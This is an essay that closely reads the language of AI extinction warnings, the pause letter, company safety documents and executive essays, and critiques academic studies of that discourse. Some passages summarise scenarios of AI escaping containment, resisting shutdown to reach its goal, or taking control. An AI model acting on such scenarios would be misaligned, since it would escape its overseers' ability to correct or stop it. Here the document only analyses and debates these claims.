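The grammatical subject of the 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", and the statement doesn't specify who should do the mitigating. It calls this work a "global priority", which suggests everyone without naming anyone. It doesn't mention who builds AI either, and describes the danger as coming "from AI" in the way that damage comes from a flood. The center could have written "from the AI that companies are building", which would have been equally true and would have pointed to several of the signatories. The statement also omits who would go extinct, although readers can easily infer that it means humans.

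The center put a short preamble above the statement, though even this was more than twice as long as the statement itself, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It mentions experts, journalists, policymakers and the public only as people who discuss the risks. A post announcing the statement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope that it would bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming ridiculous. The organisers therefore wanted to change what others felt able to discuss, which they could do without saying who should act.

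There is also an innocent reason why the sentence names no actor. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* described the wording as a way to show common concern among people who may not agree on what the risks are, and such people might also disagree about who should act. The center's press release named the companies' chiefs, so it hardly concealed their involvement, but many readers will have seen the sentence without the press release.

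The presupposition test gives a clearer result, because the negated sentence, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority", still grants that there is such a risk. The word "other" in "other societal-scale risks" does the same. People who think the danger is imaginary therefore have to reject the sentence's terms instead of simply denying it. How much they would concede by simply denying it depends on what "risk" means. They would concede almost nothing if it means any chance above zero, because few people would put the chance at exactly zero, but they would concede most of the argument if it means a chance worth worrying about. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war pushes readers towards this second meaning.

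Those comparisons also suggest that governments should respond. Governments fight pandemics and negotiate treaties about nuclear weapons, and neither danger is chiefly a consumer product. If the center had chosen climate change or tobacco instead, readers might have thought of an industry and how it behaved when it learned of the harm. The center had good reasons for its choice, because a nuclear war might kill everyone and tobacco cannot. Still, the comparisons make AI look like a matter for states and draw attention away from the firms that sell it.

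The statement gives work on AI priority alongside work on other dangers, which doesn't imply that the dangers are equally large. The Center for AI Safety then strengthened the claim by heading its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's headline used "on par". Both headlines compare the sizes of the dangers, which the signatories had not done.

### "Loss of control" in the pause letter

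In the pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asks four questions that begin "Should we". The first three concern propaganda, the automation of jobs, and the development of nonhuman minds that might replace humans. The last is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Whether readers answer yes or no, they accept that there is control to lose. They will naturally assume that people have it now, since the institute doesn't mention any control that people will gain later. Strictly, though, someone can risk losing what they don't yet have, as a boxer might risk losing a title he expects to win next month.

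It is unclear from the question who has this control. The nearest candidate is "we", but its meaning changes several times within the letter. The "we" who might develop nonhuman minds can only be a small number of engineers and the people who pay them, while the "us" whom such minds might replace is everybody. In "we call on all AI labs", "we" means the signatories. A reader can miss these changes and come away feeling that she has been developing AI herself, or steering civilisation. A warehouse worker whose software tells him which shelf to walk to next may doubt that he ever had control of civilisation.

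On a more modest reading, "control of our civilization" means only that whatever steers human affairs, however badly, is human. Nobody needs to be in charge for that, and people would still lose something if a machine took over, even though no single person had held it before. The presupposition is then true but fairly uninteresting. The letter's wording also permits a stronger reading, which critics dispute, in which people jointly direct where their civilisation goes.

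Elsewhere in the letter, the institute describes control as already missing, with AI laboratories in an "out-of-control race" and building systems that nobody, including their creators, can "reliably control". These statements are compatible with the question about civilisation, because people can lose control of the race and the systems without losing control of civilisation. But they suggest that the institute didn't assume that people control everything now. Anyone who criticises the letter for taking human control for granted has to account for both passages.

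The institute names human actors in its demands. It says that such decisions must not go to "unelected tech leaders", which implies that these leaders are making them now and that elected people or the public should do so instead. It asks laboratories and governments for the pause, and policymakers for measures such as tracking large computing resources, as Computerworld's *Tech big wigs* reported. So the complaint that warnings hide the people behind AI applies much better to the extinction statement than to the pause letter.

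Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from Bengio's research institute in Quebec, pointed out that the letter didn't call all AI development dangerous. Some readers saw only a sharper version of the letter. The trade publication All About Industries turned the letter's question, which readers could answer with no, into an assertion that we are currently risking the loss of control over our civilisation. It also brought in Skynet, the hostile computer system of the Terminator films.

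### Machines that act and people who react

Two sentences are a small sample, and an analyst who picks her own examples can usually find what she expects. Larger samples reduce this risk. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) analysed 31 English texts about AI, mostly from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They chose widely reported or cited texts by prominent technology commentators. They classed 13 as written by enthusiasts, 10 by "catastrophists" and five by critics of both, while three presented several views.

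Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found that writers often describe AI as developing by itself and always about to escape, most obviously in the catastrophist texts. One example is Bostrom's argument that it would be hard to trust any physical container to hold a superintelligence. Humans then appear as people who respond to the danger. In 2023, for example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the United States Congress that government and industry together could manage the risks. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that this lets developers take credit for controlling AI without taking responsibility for having made something that needs controlling. They also see a political problem. If technology drives events and people can only react, nobody gets to vote on whether to build it.

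They make a related objection to the word "humanity", citing the extinction statement as an example. They argue that talk of a common humanity hides the fact that some jobs are more at risk than others, and that workers in poorer countries do much of the menial labour behind AI while rich countries take most of the profit. It also makes it harder for people who lose out to organise, because everyone is supposedly on the same side. This is a fair objection to much writing about AI, but it is weaker against warnings of extinction, because extinction would not spare the rich. It applies better to the remedies, since a ban on large models would hurt some countries and companies much more than others, and the word "humanity" does little to help decide who should bear the losses.

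Bareis and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 81 scholarly papers. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or uncontrolled AI. They found 233 records, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 papers after screening the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts.

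Many of these papers compare AI with humans, using the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation), games such as chess and Go, or other benchmarks. Bareis and colleagues think these comparisons present AI as a rival that will eventually win. In a considerable proportion of the papers, AI escapes control when it becomes conscious, sentient or self-aware. According to one, AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality".

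The finding matters more for some papers than others. People say that a chess program "wants" to take the queen, but they can instead describe how the program scores positions and still predict the same next move. A warning that a system will resist shutdown because it cannot otherwise reach its goal can still hold after the same kind of rewording, but a warning that depends on a machine's fear of death cannot, unless somebody first shows that machines can feel fear. Bareis and colleagues are right that papers giving the second kind of warning tend to assume that machines can.

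The review's most striking claim is that almost none of the papers discuss the infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. In one of the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in AI will run into physical limits, such as the difficulty of making transistors ever smaller. In another, Leggett compares uncontrollable AI to the capitalist economy and suggests that people have already built a corporate machine that manipulates them better than any human could.

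The selection rule partly explains this absence. Bareis and colleagues kept only papers that focused mainly on existential risk, so they would have excluded an article about data-centre ownership that mentioned extinction only in passing. They also use phrases such as "many", "a considerable proportion" and "almost no" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether "considerable" means 20 papers or 60. They published the list of papers, so someone else could count.

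Bareis and colleagues chose the two databases because they expected indexed journals to check arguments strictly. That makes sense for studying what passes peer review, and a weak argument in such a journal is more damning than one on a blog. But leaving out books, blogs and preprints (papers posted before peer review) excludes many of the texts that supporters would consider their best. It also misses critics, as they acknowledge when they suggest that critical voices publish elsewhere. The 81 papers can't represent the whole debate, and a finding that these papers neglect companies and politics may not hold for the rest of it.

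### How one forum's subject changed

LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a good place to look for what the databases omit. *From Paperclips to Bombs* studies 884 posts on AI risk and alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers closely read a small number of posts and comments and found two styles of discussion. In the "abstract" style, writers reason about future systems whose own goals or plans lead to catastrophe, such as a machine that turns all matter into paperclips. In the "tangible" style, they discuss what people could do with existing systems, such as writing malware or making bombs.

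In a cluster of posts about language models, most writers who used the word "actor" meant "bad actors", people who would misuse the models. The team had first guessed that these writers were describing the models themselves as actors. In the abstract posts, by contrast, the danger usually came from the AI itself.

To measure how common each style was, the team wrote 32 example sentences for each. A program then scored how close each post was in meaning to each style's examples, weighting the best match at 70 percent and the average match at 30 percent, and assigned the post to the style with the higher score. Three people classified 40 of the posts by hand and agreed on an answer for each. The program matched 34 of those 40 answers, or 85 percent. Before the three people conferred, any two of them had agreed about 80 percent of the time on average. With only 40 posts, the program's true accuracy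 could be anywhere from roughly 70 to 93 percent.

The tangible share of posts rose from 28.5 percent before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent afterwards. Among the 55 percent of posts classified with more confidence, the shift was still clear, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The corresponding shift around the release of GPT-4 was about 0.3, but this result adds little because GPT-4 came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT and the two comparisons share most of their posts. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from a trend that had already begun or from an influx of new members with different interests.

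Still, this is evidence that some people who worry about extinction do look at existing technology. The forum's attention moved towards present systems, although about 60 percent of the later posts remained abstract. The change was narrower than it sounds, because the study's "tangible" risks are mostly about misuse, and a post about a biased hiring program would not clearly fit either style. The new actors are more often criminals and terrorists than companies. The team's example of a tangible post reports that anyone can undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Its writers warn about what follows "if model weights are released", a phrase that does not name who releases them.

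### Dates, probabilities and deadlines

Bareis and colleagues also found that authors often make numerical predictions. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061. One philosopher argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and two others calculate that building AI around language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues compare such figures to "technologies of distance", methods that let people trust a result without knowing who produced it. They think the numbers make authors look like experts and make it seem that somebody must act.

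This can happen, and a figure such as 0.05 percent suggests more precision than anyone has about a machine that doesn't exist. But the review underrates how useful numbers are. An author who gives a 5 percent chance of danger within the next few years tells readers how worried to be and can later look foolish, while one who writes that AI "could" be dangerous can never be wrong. A better complaint is that some numbers come without a method, which leaves readers nothing to check except the author's reputation.

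Garibay-Petersen and colleagues focus more on time. They argue that both enthusiasts and catastrophists describe a single future approaching fast, and that this leaves little room for democratic choice. In an emergency, people tend to assume that they must either think or act, and then hand power to whoever seems best able to respond. With AI that usually means the companies, perhaps helped by friendly officials. Democratic decisions are slow, so saying there is no time for them implies that someone else should decide.

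Some of their evidence supports this well. In early 2024, Time reported that Altman expected AGI in four to five years and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected it in two to three. A reader who believes them has a date to prepare for, as with an eclipse. The pause letter is different. Its signatories urgently wanted a delay, which could give legislatures more time to deliberate. Yudkowsky's warning, which Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote, is that everyone will die "if we go ahead". That warning is conditional, so he has at least two futures in mind.

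Their criticism becomes somewhat more persuasive again when applied to the details. Laboratories and outside experts were to write the safety rules during a six-month pause. Because parliaments work more slowly than laboratories, those groups would have made many of the decisions before most voters had heard of the question. The letter's opposition to rule by unelected technology leaders seems sincere, but its first practical step depended on those leaders.

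### Three tests of a sincere argument

In 2024 Westerstrand and colleagues examined whether warnings of extinction are a legitimate contribution to public debate. They relied on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who tries to reach an understanding with others makes three claims at once. If a colleague tells you that the last bus has gone, she claims that it has gone (truth), that she believes it (truthfulness), and that telling you is proper given the norms you share (rightness). You can challenge any of these claims. Habermas called talk that aims at understanding communicative action, and contrasted it with strategic action, in which a speaker influences others by means other than better arguments, for example through a hidden agenda. Your colleague's remark would be strategic if she had seen the bus waiting outside and wanted you to share her taxi fare.

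They applied the three tests to what they call the existential threat argument. It claims that people can, and perhaps inevitably will, develop AI more intelligent than humans, and that this AI could lead to extinction unless somebody controls it.

Their case that the argument fails the test of truth goes roughly as follows.

1. People who expect AGI assume that the mind arises from the physical brain, so that copying the right physical arrangement would produce a mind.
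2. This confuses a part with the whole. People see and think, and their brains do not.
3. Many real things have no useful explanation in terms of their matter. Nobody could explain the financial crisis of 2008 by describing atoms.
4. Human understanding comes from having a body and sharing a life with others, whereas language models calculate which words are likely to occur together.
5. Therefore the premise that a machine will exceed human intelligence is illogical, and the existential threat argument is not scientifically valid.

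Step 2 comes from the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who call the confusion the mereological fallacy. Even if they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A rule against saying that a brain thinks doesn't forbid anyone from building a whole machine that solves problems. Step 3 fails in a similar way, because people can make things that they can't explain at the level of physics. Nobody can explain the 2008 crisis in terms of atoms, but bankers still caused it.

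The real disagreement is over step 4. A warning about extinction depends on a machine being able to outmanoeuvre people, and it is not obvious that such a machine must understand anything. Chess programs beat world champions without knowing what a king is. Westerstrand and colleagues could reply that chess is a closed game, and that acting successfully among people requires the shared understanding that comes from living with them. Philosophers have defended versions of this serious position for decades, but others reject it, so it can't show that the argument is simply invalid. Evidence about what machines can do is also relevant, and it has changed quickly.

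The description of language models in step 4 was already loose when it was published. Such models estimate what comes next from all the text before it, so they use much more context than a table of words that occur together. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues have a similar problem with their technical evidence, which includes GPT-4's mistakes in arithmetic and its poor results on programming problems that appeared after its training. They were careful to add "for now at least", and developers have since made systems that are much better at both tasks, so a reader in late 2026 can't rely on those examples. Their point that a deployed model usually does not learn from its conversations has aged better.

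Westerstrand and colleagues also concede more than their verdict suggests. They accept that people could put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, and that AI would then be an existential risk, but they deny that AI could be one by itself. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to blame the machine or the people who deployed it, the sort of question discourse analysis is good at raising.

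They find truthfulness often lacking. They note that Altman warned about AGI while running a company whose mission is to build it, that Elon Musk seems to have been investing in his own AGI company when he signed the pause letter, and that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. They also criticise the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, who quoted the extinction statement to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2023 as an "expert consensus". That criticism is sound, because hundreds of signatures show that many experts agree but not how many disagree. But it concerns the accuracy of Dowden's description, which he could have sincerely believed.

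They admit that they can't see into anyone's mind and that some speakers are probably sincere. Yet they conclude that the remaining difficulty is telling which speakers are ignorant and which are playing strategic games. This leaves out people who know the field well, have considered the philosophical objections and still believe the warning. They can omit this group only because they think the truth test has already settled the matter. If it hasn't, their suspicion of the speakers loses much of its support and must rest on conduct such as the lobbying.

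On rightness, they consider the argument legitimate only for someone who accepts both liberal individual rights as the basis for regulating AI and a form of utilitarianism that gives great weight to tiny chances of enormous future benefits. They connect this utilitarianism to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Many people who warn about AI hold that view, but the warning doesn't require it. The death of everyone now alive would be a catastrophe according to almost any moral theory, including those that give no weight to people who don't yet exist. The critics' objection is stronger when they ask who writes the rules, since poorer countries use AI systems and supply labour to train them but have had little say over the norms that govern them.

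Although the individual verdicts differ in strength, they conclude that the argument fails all three tests and that talk of extinction is apt to serve the strategic aims of various parties. Their evidence justifies the narrower conclusion that some prominent speakers had interests their audience should have known about, and that a government minister presented a contested view as settled. Both points would be worth making even if the extinction statement were entirely true.

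### The sceptics' own sentences

Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. Its questions include whether a text justifies progress in AI with games and benchmarks, equates human and machine abilities, slides from AI to AGI, or presents catastrophe as calculable. Others concern metaphor and tone, ownership and infrastructure, and whether the writers have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. The researchers designed the checklist to identify doomsday narratives, but most of its questions apply equally to people who reject those narratives.

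The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses "incorrect claims of AI risk" and has written that AI will save the world. AI acts by itself in that phrase, as it does in the warnings, but with a good result. Andreessen, who has an obvious financial interest in the matter, also wants big AI companies "allowed" to build as fast as they can, but doesn't name who would allow it.

Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender take the opposite side from Andreessen on most things. With two co-authors of an earlier paper on the dangers of language models, they answered the pause letter by asking people to pay attention to the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies. They name an actor, which is an advantage over the extinction statement. But calling the letter's digital minds "imaginary" also assumes an answer to the question in dispute, and the four agree that it is time to act,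 so their sense of urgency is much the same as the letter's.

The most surprising case is Westerstrand and colleagues themselves, who argue against the story that AI is inevitable by insisting that human politics, economics and law are "firmly in control of technology". This is a much bolder claim than the pause letter's assumption that there was some control to lose, and they offer little evidence for it. It also fits awkwardly with their complaint that AI companies hold too much power over governments. If companies steer technology and the public can't steer the companies, then the companies are in control, not the "we" whose law and politics they describe.

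Sceptics claim expertise as well. Westerstrand and colleagues argue that AI researchers may know very little about public matters, but they base their own verdict on an "extensive body of knowledge" in the philosophy of mind. Bareis and colleagues object that numbers are used to turn authors into experts, but they choose their papers from databases whose authority comes partly from citation scores. They partly acknowledge this difficulty at the end. None of this refutes the sceptics, because everyone in the debate needs some authority to speak, and it is easier to notice other people's claims to authority than one's own.

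The grammar of discourse analysis has a similar weakness. Bareis and colleagues write that the narrative of catastrophic AI is "influencing power dynamics", and Westerstrand and colleagues write that discourses shape how people develop and regulate technology. These sentences make a narrative or discourse the actor and leave out the ministers, investors and voters who would have to read it, believe it and act on it. The analysts wouldn't accept a sentence that treated AI as the actor in this way. The omission matters because their main conclusions are about effects: that probabilities inspire trust, that talk of a sudden breakthrough creates a sense of threat, and that urgency reduces the room for democratic choice. None of the three groups asked any readers about these effects.

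Someone who reads the pause letter's question about "loss of control of our civilization" might infer that people are in control now, and feel more confident that they can stay in control. Someone else might remember only the nonhuman minds from the previous line and feel that nothing she does will matter. Close reading can explain how the same letter could produce either reaction, but to learn which is more common, researchers have to ask readers how much control they think people have, before and after they see the letter.

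## How companies and governments use the language of catastrophe

Campaigners who warn of extinction usually want others to act, whereas companies and governments that talk about catastrophe are often arguing that they should act themselves, and sometimes that nobody should interfere. Most research on this is again close reading.

### Responsible but not accountable

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to find out what the companies mean by safety. They used Google to search each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results. Two of the researchers developed labels for recurring topics and turns of phrase, and one then applied the labels to all the documents.

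They found that the companies assign responsibility to many parties but rarely say who is accountable, meaning who must explain and justify harm that has happened. Suppose a chatbot gives a sick man bad advice, and he follows it and dies. The company was responsible for testing the chatbot, the man for checking its answers and the government for writing sensible rules, but the documents give his widow little help in finding out who must explain what went wrong. Google, for example, promises to "help shape responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" without saying who would face consequences. It also advises governments to be cautious about changing liability law, because the wrong rules might "stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Anthropic asks for rules to prevent catastrophe, but wants them "as surgical as possible".

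OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, is the clearest case of a company using danger to justify its role. In it, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI thus treats a worry about powerful AI as a reason to build it. The argument has some merit, since it is hard to test safety measures without the systems they apply to. But it justifies having advanced systems to study, not releasing them to more than a hundred million users.

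The companies also compare AI with older dangerous industries. Anthropic points out that nuclear power stations monitor radiation continuously and that new aircraft undergo extensive flight tests, and argues that AI needs evaluations too. De and colleagues think such comparisons make companies look like competent stewards of a dangerous technology. Critics can also use the comparisons in their arguments, because nuclear plants and airliners need permission from a public regulator, which can withdraw it.

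The study's main weakness is how it selects and interprets texts. A search for "responsibility" and "accountability" will find documents about them, and most of the Google quotations come from just two documents. De and colleagues also don't say how many documents show each pattern. Their reading of one Google passage is especially hard to test. Google conceded that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving the decision to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues conclude that Google strengthened its authority over everything else by treating these uses as exceptions. If giving up authority counts as claiming it, a company has no way to show that it is giving up authority.

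### Two cheerful essays

Company leaders also write about the future as a whole. Researchers often analyse this writing as a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of the future that guides how people build and govern a technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea to compare countries. For example, the United States promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" programme, while South Korea tied it to national development. Their definition covers only desirable futures, but others now apply the term to feared ones as well.

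*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) extends the idea to two company heads. It compares Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about 1,000 words from September 2024, with Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared the following month and is about ten times as long. Both essays are optimistic, so they reveal more about how executives fit danger into a promise than about how they warn.

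Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. First, each writer distances himself from grand prophecy, then makes grand predictions. Amodei, for example, says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Second, each makes AI's arrival seem natural, as when Altman sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked". The phrase is active, not passive as Barkett says, but he is right that it leaves out the people who chose to fund the work. Third, each admits risks without weakening his optimism. Altman concedes that the story won't be "entirely positive", then immediately turns to the tremendous upside. Fourth, each describes a future that seems to need his company, though neither discusses competitors or revenue.

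This last finding depends heavily on interpretation. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, and Barkett reads this restraint as part of how the company comes to seem indispensable. A critic would surely have drawn the same conclusion, and more quickly, if Amodei had named it 50 times.

Barkett's larger claim is that the essays are similar because the two companies occupy similar positions. He argues that rivals have reasons to sound different, so their deeper similarities probably don't come from imitation alone. But the two men aren't very independent examples, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic and both were writing for much the same readers. Barkett says that no other firm occupies a comparable position, but he could still have compared the essays with one by an optimistic professor who has no firm. If the professor made the same four moves, the moves would belong to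 the genre rather than to the companies' position.

Barkett also considers a simpler explanation, that chief executives write such essays to support their companies' valuations and manage the risk of regulation. He accepts this but thinks it incomplete, because the essays also help create the role of a steward for humanity's future, which the writers then seem to fill naturally. But a role of this kind exists only if other people accept it, and Barkett says he has no evidence about readers and calls the essays attempts to create it.

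### Fourteen texts with scores

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to make this kind of reading depend less on the analyst's favourite examples. He listed 19 executives and investors with great power over AI, gathered 32 texts they had published since 2017, and kept two from each of the seven who had written most on the subject. The "doctrine" in his title is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems.

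He labelled sentences as supporting or opposing the doctrine, gave some labels double weight and adjusted for each text's length. The adherence score is the supporting points minus the opposing points, so a text with ten points for the doctrine and five against it scores five. The balance score is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, which is a third for this text and would be a half for one that argued both sides equally.

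The 14 texts ranged from Marc Andreessen's enthusiastic manifesto to a 2023 speech by Amodei that scored strongly against the doctrine. All but Andreessen's acknowledged risks, and in those 13 the acknowledgement led to a justification or a technological remedy. For example, the investor Hemant Taneja and his co-author ask readers to imagine the damage that "a biased or rogue artificial intelligence" could do, just after explaining that companies whose technology avoids harm "will win in the years to come".

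Pérez-Urbina calls the combination of an admitted risk and a technological solution "particularly insidious", because readers may come to see a technical fix as the natural response to any harm. That is plausible for a problem like unequal schooling, his example elsewhere, but less convincing for loss of control, which is partly a technical problem. His scheme would give two points for the doctrine to an engineer who reports a cracked bridge and proposes stronger steel. The pattern also occurs in Amodei's speech, one of the most critical texts in the collection, so it can't distinguish the doctrine's believers from its opponents.

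Pérez-Urbina also tries to explain changes over time. For five of the seven authors, the later text scored higher than the earlier one. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, argued for regulation in 2020 and wrote about a "golden age of innovation" in 2025. Pérez-Urbina warns that the two texts may simply have had different audiences. He is less careful when he takes the fact that 18 of the 19 did not sign the 2023 pause letter as a sign that they disagreed with the safety movement. Three of the 18 signed the extinction statement two months later, so they evidently objected to the pause more than to the warning.

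### How danger becomes a reason to trust the builder

Put together, the company texts support an argument that few companies would state in one place.

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Somebody will build it whatever we do.
3. The outcome therefore depends on who builds it and how carefully.
4. Only people who work on the most advanced systems understand the danger.
5. We work on them, and we are more careful than our rivals.
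6. Therefore everybody is safest if we build it, under rules that don't slow us down.

An AI company can warn that advanced AI is dangerous, insist that it will certainly be built, and claim that only the company knows how to build it safely. The company may be right about the danger and about its own skill. But its case for building the technology depends on the claim that AI will be built anyway, which leaves out whether the public wants it built at all.

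Step 2 is similarly important in the argument about AI, because without it step 1 is a reason to stop. Altman's essay supports step 2 by describing a "path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination already existed. The step is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company can cite the others as its reason for continuing.

Step 4 fails because knowledge is not the same as authority. A drug company usually knows more about its new drug than the regulator does, but it still needs permission to sell it. Every company can claim to be the most careful, as in step 5, but at most one can be right. If ministers accept the whole argument, the companies gain the access predicted in the capture argument, whether or not any of them planned it.

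The companies can reasonably reply that a company that sincerely believed in the danger, and thought its own engineers unusually careful, would write much as they do. It would publish safety documents, admit risks, propose technical remedies and ask for narrowly drawn rules.

A company's warnings of catastrophe are evidence of insincerity only if a cynical company would be more likely to write them than a sincere one, and they are weak evidence if the difference is small. Suppose we start by thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a sincere company would write such documents 90 percent of the time and a cynical one 95 percent. After reading them, we should put the chance of cynicism at about 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent we started with.

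Barkett mostly avoids this objection because his claim is about authority, and he says that Amodei's contradictions are not evidence of bad faith. Even a sincere company can gain more power over public decisions than anyone meant to give it. But if a company that deserved its authority would write the same way, the writing can't show that the authority is undeserved.

The two kinds of company should differ more in what they are willing to lose. A cynical company would lose more by committing in writing to stop at a stated point, or to let outsiders stop its work, than by making a general statement of concern. The same is true of an actual halt, such as the pauses that companies announced in 2026, although a company may also pause to protect its reputation. Pérez-Urbina similarly asks readers to compare what executives say about safety with their companies' product designs and lobbying.

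### Three groups and their remedies

Companies are not alone in claiming to know where AI is heading. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how three groups imagine the future of AI, based on a close reading of one text from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, represents people who warn of extinction. Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, represents critics who concentrate on present harms. The comparison covers what future each group wants, whom it values, what it thinks of science and how much choice it thinks people have.

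| Text | Imagined future | Who should steer AI | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligent systems pursue their own goals and wipe out humanity | Governments acting together, with a global "off switch" | Extinction |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Technology and markets produce ever more abundance | Entrepreneurs, with little interference | Stagnation |
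| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology serves marginalised communities, which may also refuse it | Those communities, as paid partners in research | AI entrenches existing inequality |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three groups makes a deterministic assumption, treating the future as fixed unless people adopt that group's remedy, which leaves little room for other policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev make the same criticism of governments, arguing that the threshold in President Biden's executive order assumes that danger grows predictably with computing power.

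But the word "unless" makes these predictions conditional, like Yudkowsky's warning about what happens "if we go ahead". MIRI demands a halt because it thinks a halt could work, and DAIR expects community resistance to change the outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev have a better case that the remedies are too narrow, since each group treats its own as the only one that would work. Even that may not be true of the wider groups, because the sample has only one text from each.

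Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer "pragmatic" governance, in which officials try policies on a small scale, record the harms that AI actually causes and revise the rules. They cite American nuclear regulators, who updated their requirements after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They acknowledge that nuclear regulators could learn from accidents because people survived them, whereas MIRI argues that an AI which had taken control would leave no second chance. They answer that most AI failures so far have been small and visible, but leave open whether this will continue. Their disagreement with MIRI depends mostly on that question, so analysing the wording of manifestos can't resolve it.

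### When a government says survival is at stake

Political scientists call it securitisation when a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that foreign drones threaten the existence of the state, and asks it to let him award contracts in secret. The minister is the speaker, the state is the threatened object, parliament is the audience and the secret contracts are the exceptional measure. If parliament agrees, he has securitised drones, even if they turn out to be harmless, but if it rejects his claim, he has only attempted to.

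In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 "speech acts" in the United States from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the news outlets CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

Researchers found two ways of talking about AI in government. In the language of threat, there is an enemy, little time and a case for extraordinary action. In the language of risk, the dangers are diffuse and lie in the future, and officials manage them through prevention, monitoring and rules. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, used the language of threat and mentioned China 696 times in one report. Militarisation accounted for 10.67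 percent of the labels in that report and regulation for 3.34 percent. In Biden's executive order, militarisation accounted for 1.60 percent and regulation for 20.32 percent.

The difference in language is real but unsurprising, because the commission's job was national security and the order largely set rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that institutional mandates explain it, but they also consider the president's politics, since most of the threat texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. They admit that they have too few texts to tell these explanations apart.

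A more basic problem is that securitisation needs an audience, and the study of 25 texts covered only the speakers. The texts show people trying to securitise AI, but we would need votes, budgets or opinion surveys to know whether they succeeded. Analysts also interpret Biden's order differently. O'Sullivan criticised it for directing its enforcement at hypothetical systems, and Oldenburg and Papyshev criticised its determinism. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think its reporting requirements could belong to normal politics, because the drug and aviation industries have similar ones. They seem right about the reporting requirements, since officials who want to learn whether large models are dangerous have to find out who is building them.

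Their reading of the extinction statement is less persuasive. They class it as threat language because it mentions extinction and nuclear war and, in their view, goes beyond conventional risk management. But it uses the word "risk" twice, names no enemy and proposes no measures. Its comparison with pandemics could just as easily suggest ordinary public health work, such as vaccination and hospital inspections.

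### Loss of control as a reason to race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. Most of the technical texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read present all of humanity as the threatened object. Aschenbrenner puts the "free world" in that place, with the United States as its representative and China as the main rival. His argument is roughly this:

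1. AI could soon speed up AI research itself and quickly become far more capable than people.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, although the problem is solvable.
3. Superintelligence would give the country that had it a decisive military advantage.
4. China could catch up, partly by stealing American secrets.
5. In a close race neither country could afford to slow down for safety, but a country with a comfortable lead could.
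6. Therefore the United States should stay well ahead, guard its laboratories and expect its government to take charge of the work.

Loss of control is usually given as a reason to slow down, but step 5 of the essay's argument makes it a reason to get further ahead. The step has some force, because a country that is 12 months ahead can spend six of them on safety and still be first, while a country that is two months ahead cannot. But the lead helps only if the leader is willing to use it up, and the rival may reduce it by speeding up in response. The argument therefore depends on trusting the winner to hold back when it has the most to lose by doing so.

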